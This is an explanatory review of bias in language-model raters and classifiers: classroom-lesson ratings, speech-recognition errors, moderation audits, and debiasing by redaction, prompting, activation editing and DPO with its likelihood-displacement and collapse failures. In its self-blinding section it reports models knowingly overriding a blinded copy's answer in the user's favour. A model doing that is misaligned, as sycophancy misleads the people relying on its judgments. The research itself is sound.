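Hao and colleagues argue that this isn't a bias against Black participants. GPT-4o agreed with the expert about as well as the second human did on Black participants' messages, and unusually well on White participants' messages. But the second human's agreement with the expert was similar for both groups (0.488 and 0.466), which suggests that their messages were about equally hard to code, so difficulty does not explain why GPT-4o did better on White participants' messages. An employer who used these codes to assess negotiation skills would have less accurate records for Black staff, even if a second human coder would have done no better.

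Only 35 of the 431 participants across the three tasks were Black and 32 were Asian, so a few people with an unusual style could produce such differences. The study gives fairly good evidence against a large gender gap but much weaker evidence about race.

### Whose labels the model matches

A comparison with human labels also depends on who did the labelling. Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, checked whether models agree more with annotators from particular groups. The researchers had GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash label comments and emails from four datasets for toxicity, offensiveness or politeness, then compared each model's label with each individual annotator's.

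The differences between groups were small, and their direction depended on the dataset. The models agreed slightly more with white annotators about offensiveness and politeness, but slightly more with non-white annotators in one of the toxicity datasets. At most, a model was about 5% more likely to agree with one group than with another. Disagreement among the annotators predicted whether a model would agree with any one of them much better than group membership did.

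Brown and colleagues conclude that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern when models label data. Their categories are too broad to fully support this conclusion. They divided annotators into white and non-white, so a model that agreed less with Black annotators and more with Asian ones could show no gap. The study also does not test for bias against the people who wrote the comments. A model could agree equally with Black and white annotators and still flag too many comments by Black authors, especially if both groups of annotators misread the same dialect.

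### Racial patterns in unreliable classroom ratings

The observers who scored the lessons that Nam and Demszky used agree so little that a racial bias in their scores can easily look like noise. Hardy looked for such a bias in those scores, in the GPT-3.5 ratings that Wang and Demszky had collected, and in ratings from smaller models that he had trained on the lesson transcripts.

By the usual measure, agreement with human observers, Hardy's own models did better than the observers themselves. On teachers' explanations, the rank correlation was 0.46 between the models' ratings and a randomly chosen observer's, and 0.27 between two observers' ratings. But Hardy estimated that lasting differences between teachers accounted for 15% of the variation in observers' ratings of explanations and none of the variation in his models' ratings. The models had probably picked up speech patterns that tend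 to accompany high scores, without measuring how well a teacher explains things.

To separate bias from noise, Hardy treated each score as an imperfect attempt to detect a true score that nobody can observe directly. If the true score is ξ, the probability that rater r gives the score k is proportional to

exp( −[k − (ξ + φᵣ)]² / (2ψᵣ²) )

Here φᵣ is the rater's bias (negative for a severe rater, positive for a lenient one) and ψᵣ is the rater's inconsistency. At least two observers scored each lesson, and most observers scored many lessons, so the method can estimate both numbers along with the true scores. Hardy then estimated φ separately for Black and White teachers. For a fair rater, φ(Black) − φ(White) is zero.

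He found racial differences in the ratings from both the human observers and the models. He reports an average difference of −0.62 on a standardised scale, apparently for the GPT ratings, which means that Black teachers were rated more harshly. The GPT ratings were less fair than the observers' on three of the four rubric items he examined most closely, while his own models were at least as fair as the observers on all four. But all of his models were biased against Black teachers on another item. Observers agreed least on that item, and fewer than 1% of its training scores were the top rating, so the models may have learned from a few unrepresentative lessons.

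The method cannot find a bias that every observer shares, because that bias becomes part of the estimated true score. Hardy similarly warns that a model trained on the observers' scores would inherit any bias they had on average.

The GPT result is the opposite of the one in the same project's cue experiment on lessons, where newer models rated a teacher described as a white woman lower than Black teachers. GPT-3.5 wasn't told the teacher's race, so its ratings could depend only on the words in the transcript. Hardy suggests that it was less familiar with African American English. The two studies also used different models and prompts, so the contrast doesn't prove that stated race and dialect have opposite effects. But a favourable response to the words "Black teacher" doesn't guarantee fair ratings for Black teachers.

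### Errors that enter with the transcript

The classroom studies used transcripts typed by people, but a system in daily use usually relies on speech recognition. If the speech recognition software makes more errors with one group's speech, a classifier that uses its transcripts will make more mistakes about that group, even if the classifier itself is unbiased.

Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025), in *It feels like we’re not meeting the criteria*, traced this effect in a system that gives feedback on online mathematics tutoring in American schools. Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, transcribes each session. A small classifier then labels "talk moves", such as asking a student to explain their reasoning. The researchers compared 18 Black and 16 white tutors, matching their remarks on length, sound quality and the speakers' age and pronouns.

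Whisper's error rate was 31% for Black tutors and 24% for white tutors. To find out whether the cause was what the tutors said or how they sounded, the researchers compared 3,042 pairs of short phrases in which a Black and a white tutor had used the same words. Whisper still made more errors for the Black tutors (46% against 41%), which points to their pronunciation or some other feature of the sound.

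The next table shows the classifier's F1 scores. F1 combines the share of talk moves the classifier found with the share of its detections that were right, and a perfect score is 1.

| Labels | F1, white tutors | F1, Black tutors | Remarks with a talk move, white tutors | Remarks with a talk move, Black tutors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | – | – | 23.3% | 27.1% |
| Classifier, human transcript | 0.64 | 0.66 | 22.2% | 25.5% |
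| Classifier, Whisper transcript | 0.54 | 0.51 | 19.8% | 20.2% |

According to the experts, the Black tutors used more talk moves. The classifier also found more talk moves by Black tutors when it read human transcripts, but the difference almost disappeared with Whisper's transcripts. No prompt or record mentioned race. An instruction to ignore the speaker's race could not have helped, because the classifier never received the missing words.

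Ezema and colleagues reduced the problem by fine-tuning Whisper on equal amounts of speech from Black and white tutors. The classifier's F1 score rose to 0.58 for Black tutors and stayed at 0.54 for white tutors, although Whisper still made more errors for Black tutors. Training the classifier on Whisper's faulty transcripts helped much less. The classifier comparison included only 26 tutors, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

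### Students who dispute their labels

Even with a perfect transcript, speakers may disagree with how a model labels their words. In *When Youth Enter The Chat* (Santos-Deonizio, Malamut and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.1 labelled what students said during group work in an eighth-grade mathematics class. Measured against labels from adult educators, its F1 score ranged from 0.47 for disagreeing with a classmate to 0.95 for asking a question. The researchers then showed four multilingual students the labels for their own conversations.

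The students accepted most of the labels, but some of their objections were convincing. While working on a problem, Ximena complained that maths made her angry, and the model labelled this "off-task". She replied that she was "talking about math but not in a good way". Diego counted "Sixty. Seventy." and the model labelled this a mathematical claim. He explained that a claim means giving an answer, which is also how the researchers understood the category. He was only guessing when he said that the answer felt like 28, and the scheme had no label for a guess.

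The misclassification of Diego's counting is an ordinary error that more labels from adults could reveal. But the scheme has no category for guesses, so adult coders using it would also have had to choose another label. The model could match them perfectly and still misdescribe what Diego was doing.

Four students are enough to show that a scheme lacks a category, since one good example would do. They are too few to estimate how often such problems occur, and without a comparison group the study can't show whether multilingual students are affected more than others. A student's account also isn't automatically the right label. Students have a reason to deny being off-task, and a teacher who wants to know how much time went into solving the problem might reasonably exclude a complaint about mathematics.

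### Small gaps and large shifts

Several of these studies found small differences between groups. This is compatible with the finding that a stated credential or ethnicity sometimes changed a model's answers a great deal.

The simplest reason is that the inputs differ. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) describes an experiment by Warr in which ChatGPT 3.5 changed its scores for identical student writing when the prompt described students of a different race or social class. Yang, Raković and colleagues gave GPT-4o no such description with the essays it scored, so the model could be very sensitive to one without their results showing it.

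Without a sentence stating the writer's group, the model has to infer it, and often it can't. GPT-4o guessed gender for only 8% of the essays. If it recognised 8% of girls and took half a point off each of their scores, the average score for all girls would fall by only 0.04 points. That would be hard to detect, even though stating gender outright would lower every girl's score by half a point.

Accuracy measures can also miss a bias in the scores. If a model marks every essay by one group half a point too high and every essay by a second group half a point too low, its average absolute error is 0.5 points for both groups, so the accuracy gap is zero. But equally good essays from the two groups get marks a full point apart.

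Conversely, the tutoring classifier could ignore every statement about a speaker's race and still be less accurate for Black tutors. A cue experiment would not detect this, because it uses the same transcript each time.

### Auditing systems in use

Evidence from deployed systems is limited. The tutoring study provides some, since coaches already use the system's feedback, though not to evaluate tutors. In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent about five million queries to five commercial content moderation services, including ones from OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft. The services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. They flagged too many reclaimed slurs and replies to hate speech, and missed hate speech that avoided explicit terms.

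These results concern the content of posts. Black users may well post more of the harmless content that the services flag, but the audit could not test this because it did not use posts whose authors had stated their race. It also tested the services from outside, on existing research datasets, so its results don't cover what a platform does with the scores.

The demographic group of a speaker or writer is often the hardest information to get. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) audits a research system for moderating TikTok clips, and compares clips by language because the data contain no demographic labels. The researchers did not guess the speakers' demographics because such guesses can themselves be biased. They kept the 9% of clips without a clear language as a separate group, because leaving them out could have hidden a disparity.

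A proper audit of a moderation system would need a random sample of posts, including ones the platform had removed, from authors who had chosen to say which group they belong to. For each post, it would need the classifier's exact input, including any transcript or account information the platform's software adds, and the score, final decision and model version. Several people would have to label each post without seeing the system's decision, and some of them should belong to the author's community.

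An audit would also need a fairly large sample. If a system wrongly flags 10% of one group's harmless posts and 15% of another's, auditors need nearly 700 harmless posts from each group, all by different authors, for an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. To learn whether the system's response to identity causes the gap, they would also need permission to rerun the same posts with the account information changed or removed.

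## Attempts to remove the bias without retraining

Many institutions use language models over the internet and cannot retrain them. They can still change what the model reads and how they ask for an answer. Anyone with the model's weights can also alter its internal calculations while it runs.

### Deleting the cue

The simplest remedy is to delete the social information before the model sees it. This works when the information is in a separate sentence, as the cues were in the classroom experiment.

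Deletion is less reliable when the rest of the text also reveals who the author is. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) made 4,000 versions of 100 anonymised résumés for the Singapore job market. They varied details such as languages, hobbies and volunteering to suggest one of four ethnicities and one of two genders. Models inferred ethnicity and gender accurately and favoured the versions that suggested Chinese and Caucasian men.

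An employer could delete the languages as well, since they often have their own field. *Beyond the Name* (2026) examines what models can still infer from the remaining prose. Models reached the maximum score of 1.000 when the cues were prominent, and their scores differed only when the cues were faint. However, a model that infers an applicant's background does not necessarily discriminate. In 41,717 paired comparisons where a model had to choose between two candidates, one group's selection rate appeared to be 0.39 times the other's because of the question format and the order of the candidates.

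Some details that reveal identity are also relevant to the decision. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymised résumés. Two of the colleges, Howard and Morehouse, are historically Black, and the other two, Georgetown and Emory, are predominantly white colleges of similar standing in the same cities. Models favoured the candidates from Howard and Morehouse. An employer could hide the college, but would then know less about the applicant's education.

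If only part of a task needs the social context, the software can make two requests and include the context in only one. A school could ask for an essay's score without mentioning the student's learning disability, then mention it when asking for feedback. Splitting the task does not help with classifying a reclaimed slur, because the label itself can depend on who is speaking.

A model can also delete the biasing facts itself. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), a model sends the redacted question to a fresh copy of itself and receives its decision. This reduced both sycophancy and the effects of race and gender. Models could not get the same result by imagining that they did not know the facts. However, they sometimes knowingly overrode the copy's answer in the user's favour. Getting models to write good redactions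 is also still an open problem.

Using a language model to rewrite a text without a biasing cue can leave most of the bias in place. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that score answers to questions. One of the cues it tested was a note saying that most reviewers had found the answer unhelpful. Having a language model rewrite the text to remove such notes undid only 9% of the shift in scores. Deleting the note would have undone all of it, because the answer itself had not changed. Xu and colleagues argue that software in everyday use could not identify which words to delete. However, a district that adds teachers' records to its own prompts would know which words to delete.

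### Four remedies for the lesson ratings

Nam and Demszky also tested four remedies that leave the cue in the prompt, using GPT-5 and the larger Llama model. They averaged five answers to the same prompt. They split each transcript into quarters and averaged the four ratings. They added the sentence "Only consider information relevant to the task." Finally, they asked the model to write out its reasoning along with the rating. The table shows how sensitive the ratings were to the teacher's experience.

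| Model and item | No remedy | Five answers | Split transcript | Instruction | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, classroom management | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5, instructional dialogue | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5, positive climate | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Llama 8B, classroom management | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Llama 8B, instructional dialogue | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
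| Llama 8B, positive climate | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.17 | −0.03 |

Averaging five answers made little difference to the bias, because averaging only reduces random error. If the cue has raised the model's typical rating for a prompt by 0.4 points, the average will still be 0.4 points too high. Averaging didn't make Llama more accurate either. On instructional dialogue, its rank correlation with the experts was 0.13 with one answer and 0.08 with five.

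Splitting the transcript made Llama much more sensitive to the cue, possibly because the cue counts for more when the model has less evidence to weigh against it. Suppose a model gives the cue as much weight as a quarter of a lesson. The cue then supplies a fifth of the total weight when the model reads the whole transcript, but half when it reads a single quarter. Averaging the four ratings does not help, because the cue has shifted all of them in the same direction. Nam and Demszky did not test this explanation, and it fits GPT-5's results less well, since splitting raised GPT-5's sensitivity on classroom management but lowered it on instructional dialogue.

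The added instruction had almost no overall effect. Averaged over the three items, GPT-5's sensitivity rose from 0.34 to 0.36 and Llama's fell from 0.31 to 0.28. The original prompt already included an instruction to base the rating on the transcript, and the new sentence doesn't specify which information is irrelevant. A model that treats experience as relevant to classroom management could follow the instruction and still factor experience into its rating.

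Written reasoning worked best, reducing GPT-5's sensitivity to experience by 27% to 52% on these items and almost eliminating Llama's on two of them. But it also made GPT-5 more sensitive to who was asking. On classroom management, the gap between a teacher's request and a coach's grew from 0.36 to 0.49.

Reasoning can fail to remove the bias because the cue affects the reasoning as well as the rating. Nam and Demszky print pairs of explanations that a model gave for the same lesson. When the prompt described an experienced teacher, Llama called the classroom management effective and cited the teacher asking students to read the lesson's objective together. When the prompt described an inexperienced teacher, Llama mentioned the same request but added that "the class quickly becomes disorganized". GPT-5 rated students' reasoning "high" when the teacher asked but "moderate" when a coach asked,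 telling the coach that the teacher had prompted most of it. These are selected examples, and two explanations written without any cue might also differ, so the pairs don't show how often a cue changes the reasoning.

The paper reports sensitivities for splitting, the instruction and written reasoning, but no accuracy figures. When reasoning reduced Llama's sensitivity, its ratings could therefore have become more or less accurate.

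### Prompts that claim to reduce bias

More specific instructions can work in a simple test. Karvonen and Marks asked models whether to interview job applicants and tried four anti-bias instructions, which ranged from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fairness principles. When the prompt contained little else, the applicant's race made almost no difference to the interview rate.

The bias returned when the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page were added. With Meta's description, the gap in favour of Black candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in Mistral Small, and it was 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models also favoured women over men, generally by a smaller margin. Meta's description included a statement that the company wants people from all backgrounds, but removing such phrases left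 the gaps about the same.

Written reasoning did not reliably remove the bias here either. It eliminated the racial gap in the commercial models, but the gap returned when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. The reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even for the 63 résumés where changing the candidate's race or gender changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision.

The added context may have revealed an existing bias instead of creating one. With the simple prompt, there may have been few candidates close enough to the cut-off for a small preference to change the decision. Either way, an employer would have to test the exact prompt it plans to use, because a good result with a shorter prompt may not carry over.

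A detailed scoring rubric may not help much either. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared one with a bare request to score an answer from 1 to 10. The rubric lowered the scores, but answers with added biasing features still scored below clean ones by about the same margin. This is weak evidence about social cues, because the added features included factual errors and irrelevant references, which a good judge should penalise.

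In *Debiasing Large Language Models toward Social Factors in Online Behavior Analytics*, Salemi, Krishnan and Purohit (2026) claim that a prompting method reduces bias in classification, but they mean something different by bias. They had three small models classify tweets about natural disasters, for example as seeking or offering help. The model first describes the author's goal or summarises the tweet, and the software then adds this text to the classification prompt as a hint. For tweets about one wildfire, the hint raised Llama 3's macro-F1 score (the average of the F1 scores for each label) from 80.8 to 88.7.

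Salemi and colleagues use "social-attribution bias" to mean giving the wrong weight to people's goals or circumstances when explaining their behaviour. They measure it only by how often the model's label is correct, and never change a fact about the author to see whether the label changes. The gain is therefore good evidence that the hints improve classification, but no evidence that they reduce sensitivity to social cues. The method might even increase that sensitivity if a model assigns different goals to authors from different groups.

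Salemi and colleagues also tried telling the models to remove bias from their answers and answer again. On the wildfire tweets, this lowered Llama 3's score to 79.6 and Mistral's from 77.6 to 74.0, but it raised scores on some other datasets. These figures likewise measure only accuracy.

### Editing a model's activations

Each layer of a language model represents every word or part of a word in a text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and look for a direction in that space that corresponds to a concept such as race.

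To find a direction for race, Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for prompts about White candidates and for prompts about Black candidates, then took the difference. After some rescaling, this gave a direction u of length 1. They found a direction for gender in the same way. If v is the list of activations at one point in the text, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u, the edit is

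v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

The product v·u measures how far v extends along u. After the edit, this value is always b, because v′·u = v·u − (v·u − b) = b. Every candidate therefore has the same value along the race direction, and the part of v at right angles to that direction is unchanged. Karvonen and Marks made this edit for both race and gender at every layer and every point in the text.

In four models with public weights, the edit reduced the gaps in interview rates to less than 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually to less than 1. It also reduced the effect of college affiliation, although Karvonen and Marks had found the directions using names in invented scenarios. This suggests the models had been inferring race from the college. The edit also has an advantage over deletion, since the employer can leave the college on the résumé.

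The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 0.10 percentage points for Mistral Small, 0.48 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.11 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.71 for Gemma-3 12B. A cruder edit, which set the value along each direction to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

In settings without bias, the edit changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8%, so the models had not started accepting or rejecting everyone. But Karvonen and Marks had no correct decisions to compare the models' choices with, so the experiment can't show whether an edited model still picks the better candidates. The edit also requires access to the model's weights, which customers of GPT-5 do not have. Users with access can switch the edit off for tasks where race or gender is relevant.

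Xu and colleagues looked for similar directions in three judge models, using seven kinds of irrelevant cue. One was the author's social identity, though the negative version was a note attributing the answer to an extremist, an unusual choice of identity. Such notes lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 1 to 10. Adding the corresponding direction to the activations for an answer without a note shifted the scores by 2.65 points, compared with only 0.28 for a random direction of the same size. The direction can therefore affect the score causally.

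Xu and colleagues then tried to undo the bias by subtracting the direction. They tested this on cues about citations, other reviewers' opinions and how carefully someone had revised the answer, but not on cues about identity. The subtraction removed 52% to 62% of the shift in Llama's scores, and 45% to 54% on examples not used to find the direction. It also changed the order of the answers, with a rank correlation of 0.67 to 0.83 between the corrected scores and the judge's original scores. When they required a correlation of at least 0.85, the subtraction removed only 38% to 45% of the shift.

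Xu and colleagues present the subtraction as a test of what causes the bias, not as a remedy. They applied it only to answers whose scores the cue had lowered by at least two points. In everyday use, nobody would know which answers these were, and subtracting the same amount from an unaffected answer would probably make its score too high. The edit by Karvonen and Marks avoids this problem because it moves each activation only as far as the midpoint.

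The activations could also help identify the judgments that need checking. Xu and colleagues used them to predict which answers a judge would mark down because of a cue. Their predictor ranked an affected answer above an unaffected one 82% of the time on three sets of questions that they had not used to build it. A language model that read only the text did so about 63% of the time. An institution could send the answers with the highest predicted risk to a human marker.

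## How direct preference optimisation works and why it can collapse

Anyone who has a model's weights can also retrain it so that the cue no longer changes its answers. Nam and Demszky do this with a form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced as a simpler way to train models on human preferences. DPO can make both the chosen and the rejected answers in its training pairs less likely, and it can produce a classifier that gives every text the same score.

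### From preferences to a loss

Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model gives the answer y to the prompt x, and let π₀ be a frozen copy of the model from before this training, called the reference model. DPO assumes that each answer has a hidden quality score, or reward, r(x, y), and that the answer with the higher reward usually wins a comparison. Under the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, the probability that someone prefers y to y′ is

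P(y beats y′) = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

With equal rewards, each answer wins half the time. With a lead of 2, the better answer wins 88% of the time.

The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate reward model to estimate r from people's choices. It then trains the language model to produce answers with high estimated rewards. These estimates are only reliable for answers similar to the ones people compared, so the method includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model. It looks for the π that maximises

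(average of r(x, y)) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The average is over the model's answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of the natural logarithm of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) over the same answers. It is zero when the two models are identical. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty, so a smaller β lets the model move further from the reference.

This problem has a known solution:

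π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

The best model multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x) is the total that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Computing it would mean adding up a term for every possible answer, which is impractical. Rafailov and colleagues avoid this by solving the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

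Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. For a chosen answer y and a rejected answer y′, the difference in reward, called the margin, and the DPO loss are

m = β [ log( π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) ) − log( π(y′|x)/π₀(y′|x) ) ]

loss = −log σ(m)

Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss over all pairs. It needs no separate reward model and generates no new answers.

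At the start, π and π₀ are identical, so m is 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693. Each training step pushes up the log-probability of the chosen answer and pushes down that of the rejected answer, both with strength β × σ(−m). Since σ(−m) starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the margin grows, pairs the model already separates well have little influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model could degenerate.

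### Turning a bias into training pairs

For the lesson ratings, let x be the transcript with its rubric and c the sentence about the teacher. The chosen answer y is the model's assessment without c, and the rejected answer y′ is its assessment with c. In Nam and Demszky's method, each answer includes written reasoning as well as a rating. The training then computes every probability with the cue in the prompt:

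m = β [ log( π(y|x, c)/π₀(y|x, c) ) − log( π(y′|x, c)/π₀(y′|x, c) ) ]

The prompt has to include the cue because the bias appears only when the model reads it. If the cue doesn't change the answer, the two answers in the pair are identical, so m stays at zero and the pair has no effect on training.

Pairs of this kind need no human preferences, which removes one source of bias. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, simulated annotators who favoured answers signed with names suggesting a particular gender and race. After training on their choices, an initially balanced model gave the favoured kind of signature a probability of 0.96. DPO uses only the annotator's choice between two answers, so it cannot separate an answer's quality from the annotator's prejudice. A model's cue-free assessment cannot be a reaction to the cue, but it may contain other errors, such as a bias against a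 dialect in the transcript.

The choice of β matters a good deal here. Let p(y) be the original model's probability of giving the rating y without the cue, and q(y) its probability with the cue. Ratings appear as the chosen answer in proportion to p and as the rejected answer in proportion to q, which implies a reward of log(p(y)/q(y)). With unlimited pairs for a lesson, the loss would therefore be lowest when π(y|x, c) is proportional to

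q(y) × ( p(y)/q(y) )^(1/β)

If β is 1, this equals p(y), so the model answers as if the cue were absent. Nam and Demszky use a β of 0.1, which raises the ratio to the tenth power. Suppose an unfavourable cue changes the probabilities of a 4, a 5 and a 6 from 40%, 50% and 10% to 55%, 40% and 5%. The formula then gives the 6 a probability of 93%, so a cue that used to lower the rating now raises it. Real training has only a few pairs per lesson and stops well before this point, but it could still overcorrect.

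### A lower loss with a less likely answer

The loss depends only on how the chosen answer's probability has changed relative to the rejected one's. Suppose that β is 0.1, the chosen answer's log-probability falls by 2 and the rejected answer's falls by 22:

m = 0.1 × ( −2 − (−22) ) = 2

loss = −log σ(2) ≈ 0.127

The loss has dropped from 0.693 to 0.127, although the chosen answer is now only 14% as likely as before (exp(−2) ≈ 0.14). The loss would be the same if the chosen answer's log-probability had risen by 10 and the rejected answer's had fallen by 10.

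*C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes this as having one equation for two unknowns. In its example, the reference model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.02 and the rejected answer 0.01, and training aims to make the chosen answer 20 times as likely as the rejected one. Raising the probabilities to 0.4 and 0.02 meets this target, but so does lowering them to 0.001 and 0.00005. (The paper prints the last figure as 0.0002, which would make the ratio only 5.) The two probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, which limits how far both can rise, but both can fall almost to zero.

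In practice, the probabilities of both chosen and rejected answers do fall. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (Sasaki and Sato, 2026) reports that during training the log-probability of chosen answers fell by 61, from −247.2 to −308.3, and that of rejected answers fell by 178, from −258.9 to −436.9, so the gap between them widened by 117. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that both probabilities also fall on data the model has not trained on.

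### Why chosen answers lose probability

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the probability of the chosen answers. Whether it does harm depends on which answers become more likely instead. In their simplest experiment, they trained models on a single prompt asking whether they agreed with a statement. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell at one point from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as "yes" became more likely, which is harmless. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and the opposite answer, "Yes", became more likely.

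Razin and colleagues' explanation is that a model represents each possible next word as a list of numbers, and training moves the model's internal state along the difference between the chosen word's list and the rejected word's. When "No" is chosen over "Never", this direction leads away from negation and towards "Yes", because "Never" is roughly a stronger "No". The chosen answer's probability tends to fall more when the two answers are more similar. For longer answers, Razin and colleagues measured similarity from the model's internal representations. This measure correctly ranked groups of training pairs by how much probability their chosen answers lost, but the number of edits separating the two answers did not.

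Preference pairs made to remove a bias may be especially vulnerable to collapse, because two assessments of the same lesson can be very similar. If a model represents digits in numerical order, training it to prefer a 5 to a 4 could also make a 6 or a 7 more likely. This is a conjecture, since the experiment did not include ratings.

The effect can be severe in realistic training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests more often, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For over 70% of the prompts, both the chosen and the rejected answer were refusals, so training lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another and made compliance more likely.

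Another explanation is the "squeezing effect" described in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), in which pushing down an unlikely answer mainly raises the probability of whichever answer is already the most likely. If both answers are single words following the same prompt, the upward push on the chosen word cancels this side effect on the scores of other words. Once longer answers diverge, training pushes the rejected text down with no matching upward push in the same context. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports the effect in Pythia-410M, a small model whose probability became concentrated on its most confident outputs while the probabilities of both chosen and rejected answers fell.

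*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) recounts an argument that DPO must lower the probability of chosen answers. Over answers sampled from the reference model, the average of log(π/π₀) is minus a KL divergence, so it cannot be positive. This applies to chosen answers if they are typical outputs of the reference model for the training prompt. In the bias pairs, however, it is the rejected answers that are typical, because the original model wrote them with the cue in the prompt, while the chosen answers come from a prompt without it. If the trained model learned to answer exactly as the original did without the cue, the log-probability of the chosen answers would rise on average by KL(p ‖ q), where p and q are the original model's answer distributions without and with the cue. A fall in that average is therefore a sign that the model is not learning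 to answer as it would without the cue.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace the problem to the penalty for leaving the reference model. They prove that the DPO loss would be the same if this penalty covered only the answers in the training data. When an answer's probability changes by a factor t, its share of the penalty is proportional to t log t. This is negative for t between 0 and 1 and lowest at about 0.37, so making an answer less likely makes its share negative. The total penalty can never be negative across all possible answers, but it can be across just the two in a training pair. When the penalty covers only those two, the best solution cuts both to 37% of their original probability or less, provided that some answer outside the data has at least as high a reward.

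The theorem describes an ideal solution, not the course of training, so Pipano and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts. Of the chosen summaries whose probability fell during the first pass through the data, 99.63% kept losing probability in each of the next three passes. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's 51.8% of the time after one pass but only 34.7% after four. When they instead used a penalty that is lowest at t = 1, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries 51.0% of the time after four passes, although chosen summaries still lost some probability. Their β was 0.01, which made the penalty ten times weaker than in the teacher-rating experiment, where probabilities may have fallen less.

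### Why a classifier can give every text the same score

Constant-output collapse is a separate problem, in which the model gives every lesson the same score. Such a model is completely insensitive to cues, and the DPO loss does little to prevent this outcome. Each pair contains some information about its lesson, since the chosen answer is the model's own cue-free rating, but the loss never compares one lesson with another.

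This can go wrong with the numbers from the earlier example. Suppose the model rates lesson A 5 and lesson B 3 without a cue, and an unfavourable cue lowers each rating by a point. With the cue in the prompt, the model gives the lowered rating (the rejected one) a probability of 60% and the original rating (the chosen one) 30%. If the chosen rating's log-probability then falls by 2 and the rejected one's by 22, the chosen rating's probability drops to 4% and the rejected one's to almost zero. The remaining 96% has to go to other ratings. If it goes to 6 for both lessons, the model's ratings no longer distinguish between them, yet the loss for each pair is still 0.127.

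A model can also collapse while the chosen answers become more likely. If it rates most lessons 4 without a cue, 5 with a favourable cue and 3 with an unfavourable one, always answering 4 agrees with the chosen rating in most pairs. Chosen answers can also lose probability without any collapse, as when a classifier switches from "Yes" to "yes" but gives the same verdicts. Nam and Demszky, whose models collapsed under ordinary DPO, point out that the loss fixes only relative probabilities. This explains the drift of both lessons to 6, but not why a model would settle on the rating it chose most often.

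The loss permits a constant answer but does not require one. Training may produce one because making the same rating more likely for every prompt is easier than learning to ignore one sentence while still judging thousands of words of transcript. The squeezing effect could also contribute if the same rating is already the most likely for most lessons. Both explanations are plausible, but neither has been tested directly.

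### Adding correct labels

Nam and Demszky try to prevent the collapse by adding a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) term, which makes the experts' ratings more probable. If y* is the expert's rating, the combined loss is

total loss = w₁ × (DPO loss) + w₂ × ( −log π(y*|x) )

The weights w₁ and w₂ set the importance of each part. Suppose the experts gave lesson A a 5 and lesson B a 2. A model that treats both lessons alike minimises the SFT term by giving each of these ratings a probability of 50%, for an average loss of 0.693. A model that tells the lessons apart can bring the term close to zero, so a constant answer no longer gives the lowest total loss.

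This protection is weaker when most of the labels are the same. If experts rated 90% of lessons a 4, a model could assign that rating a 90% probability for every lesson and have an average SFT loss of only 0.33, even though its most likely rating would always be 4. The classroom data have a similar imbalance, with most scores in the middle of the scale.

The SFT term also uses the prompt without the cue, so a model could rate lessons well without a cue and give them all the same score whenever one is present. This is unlikely, because the same weights produce both answers, but a test of accuracy should include prompts with cues.

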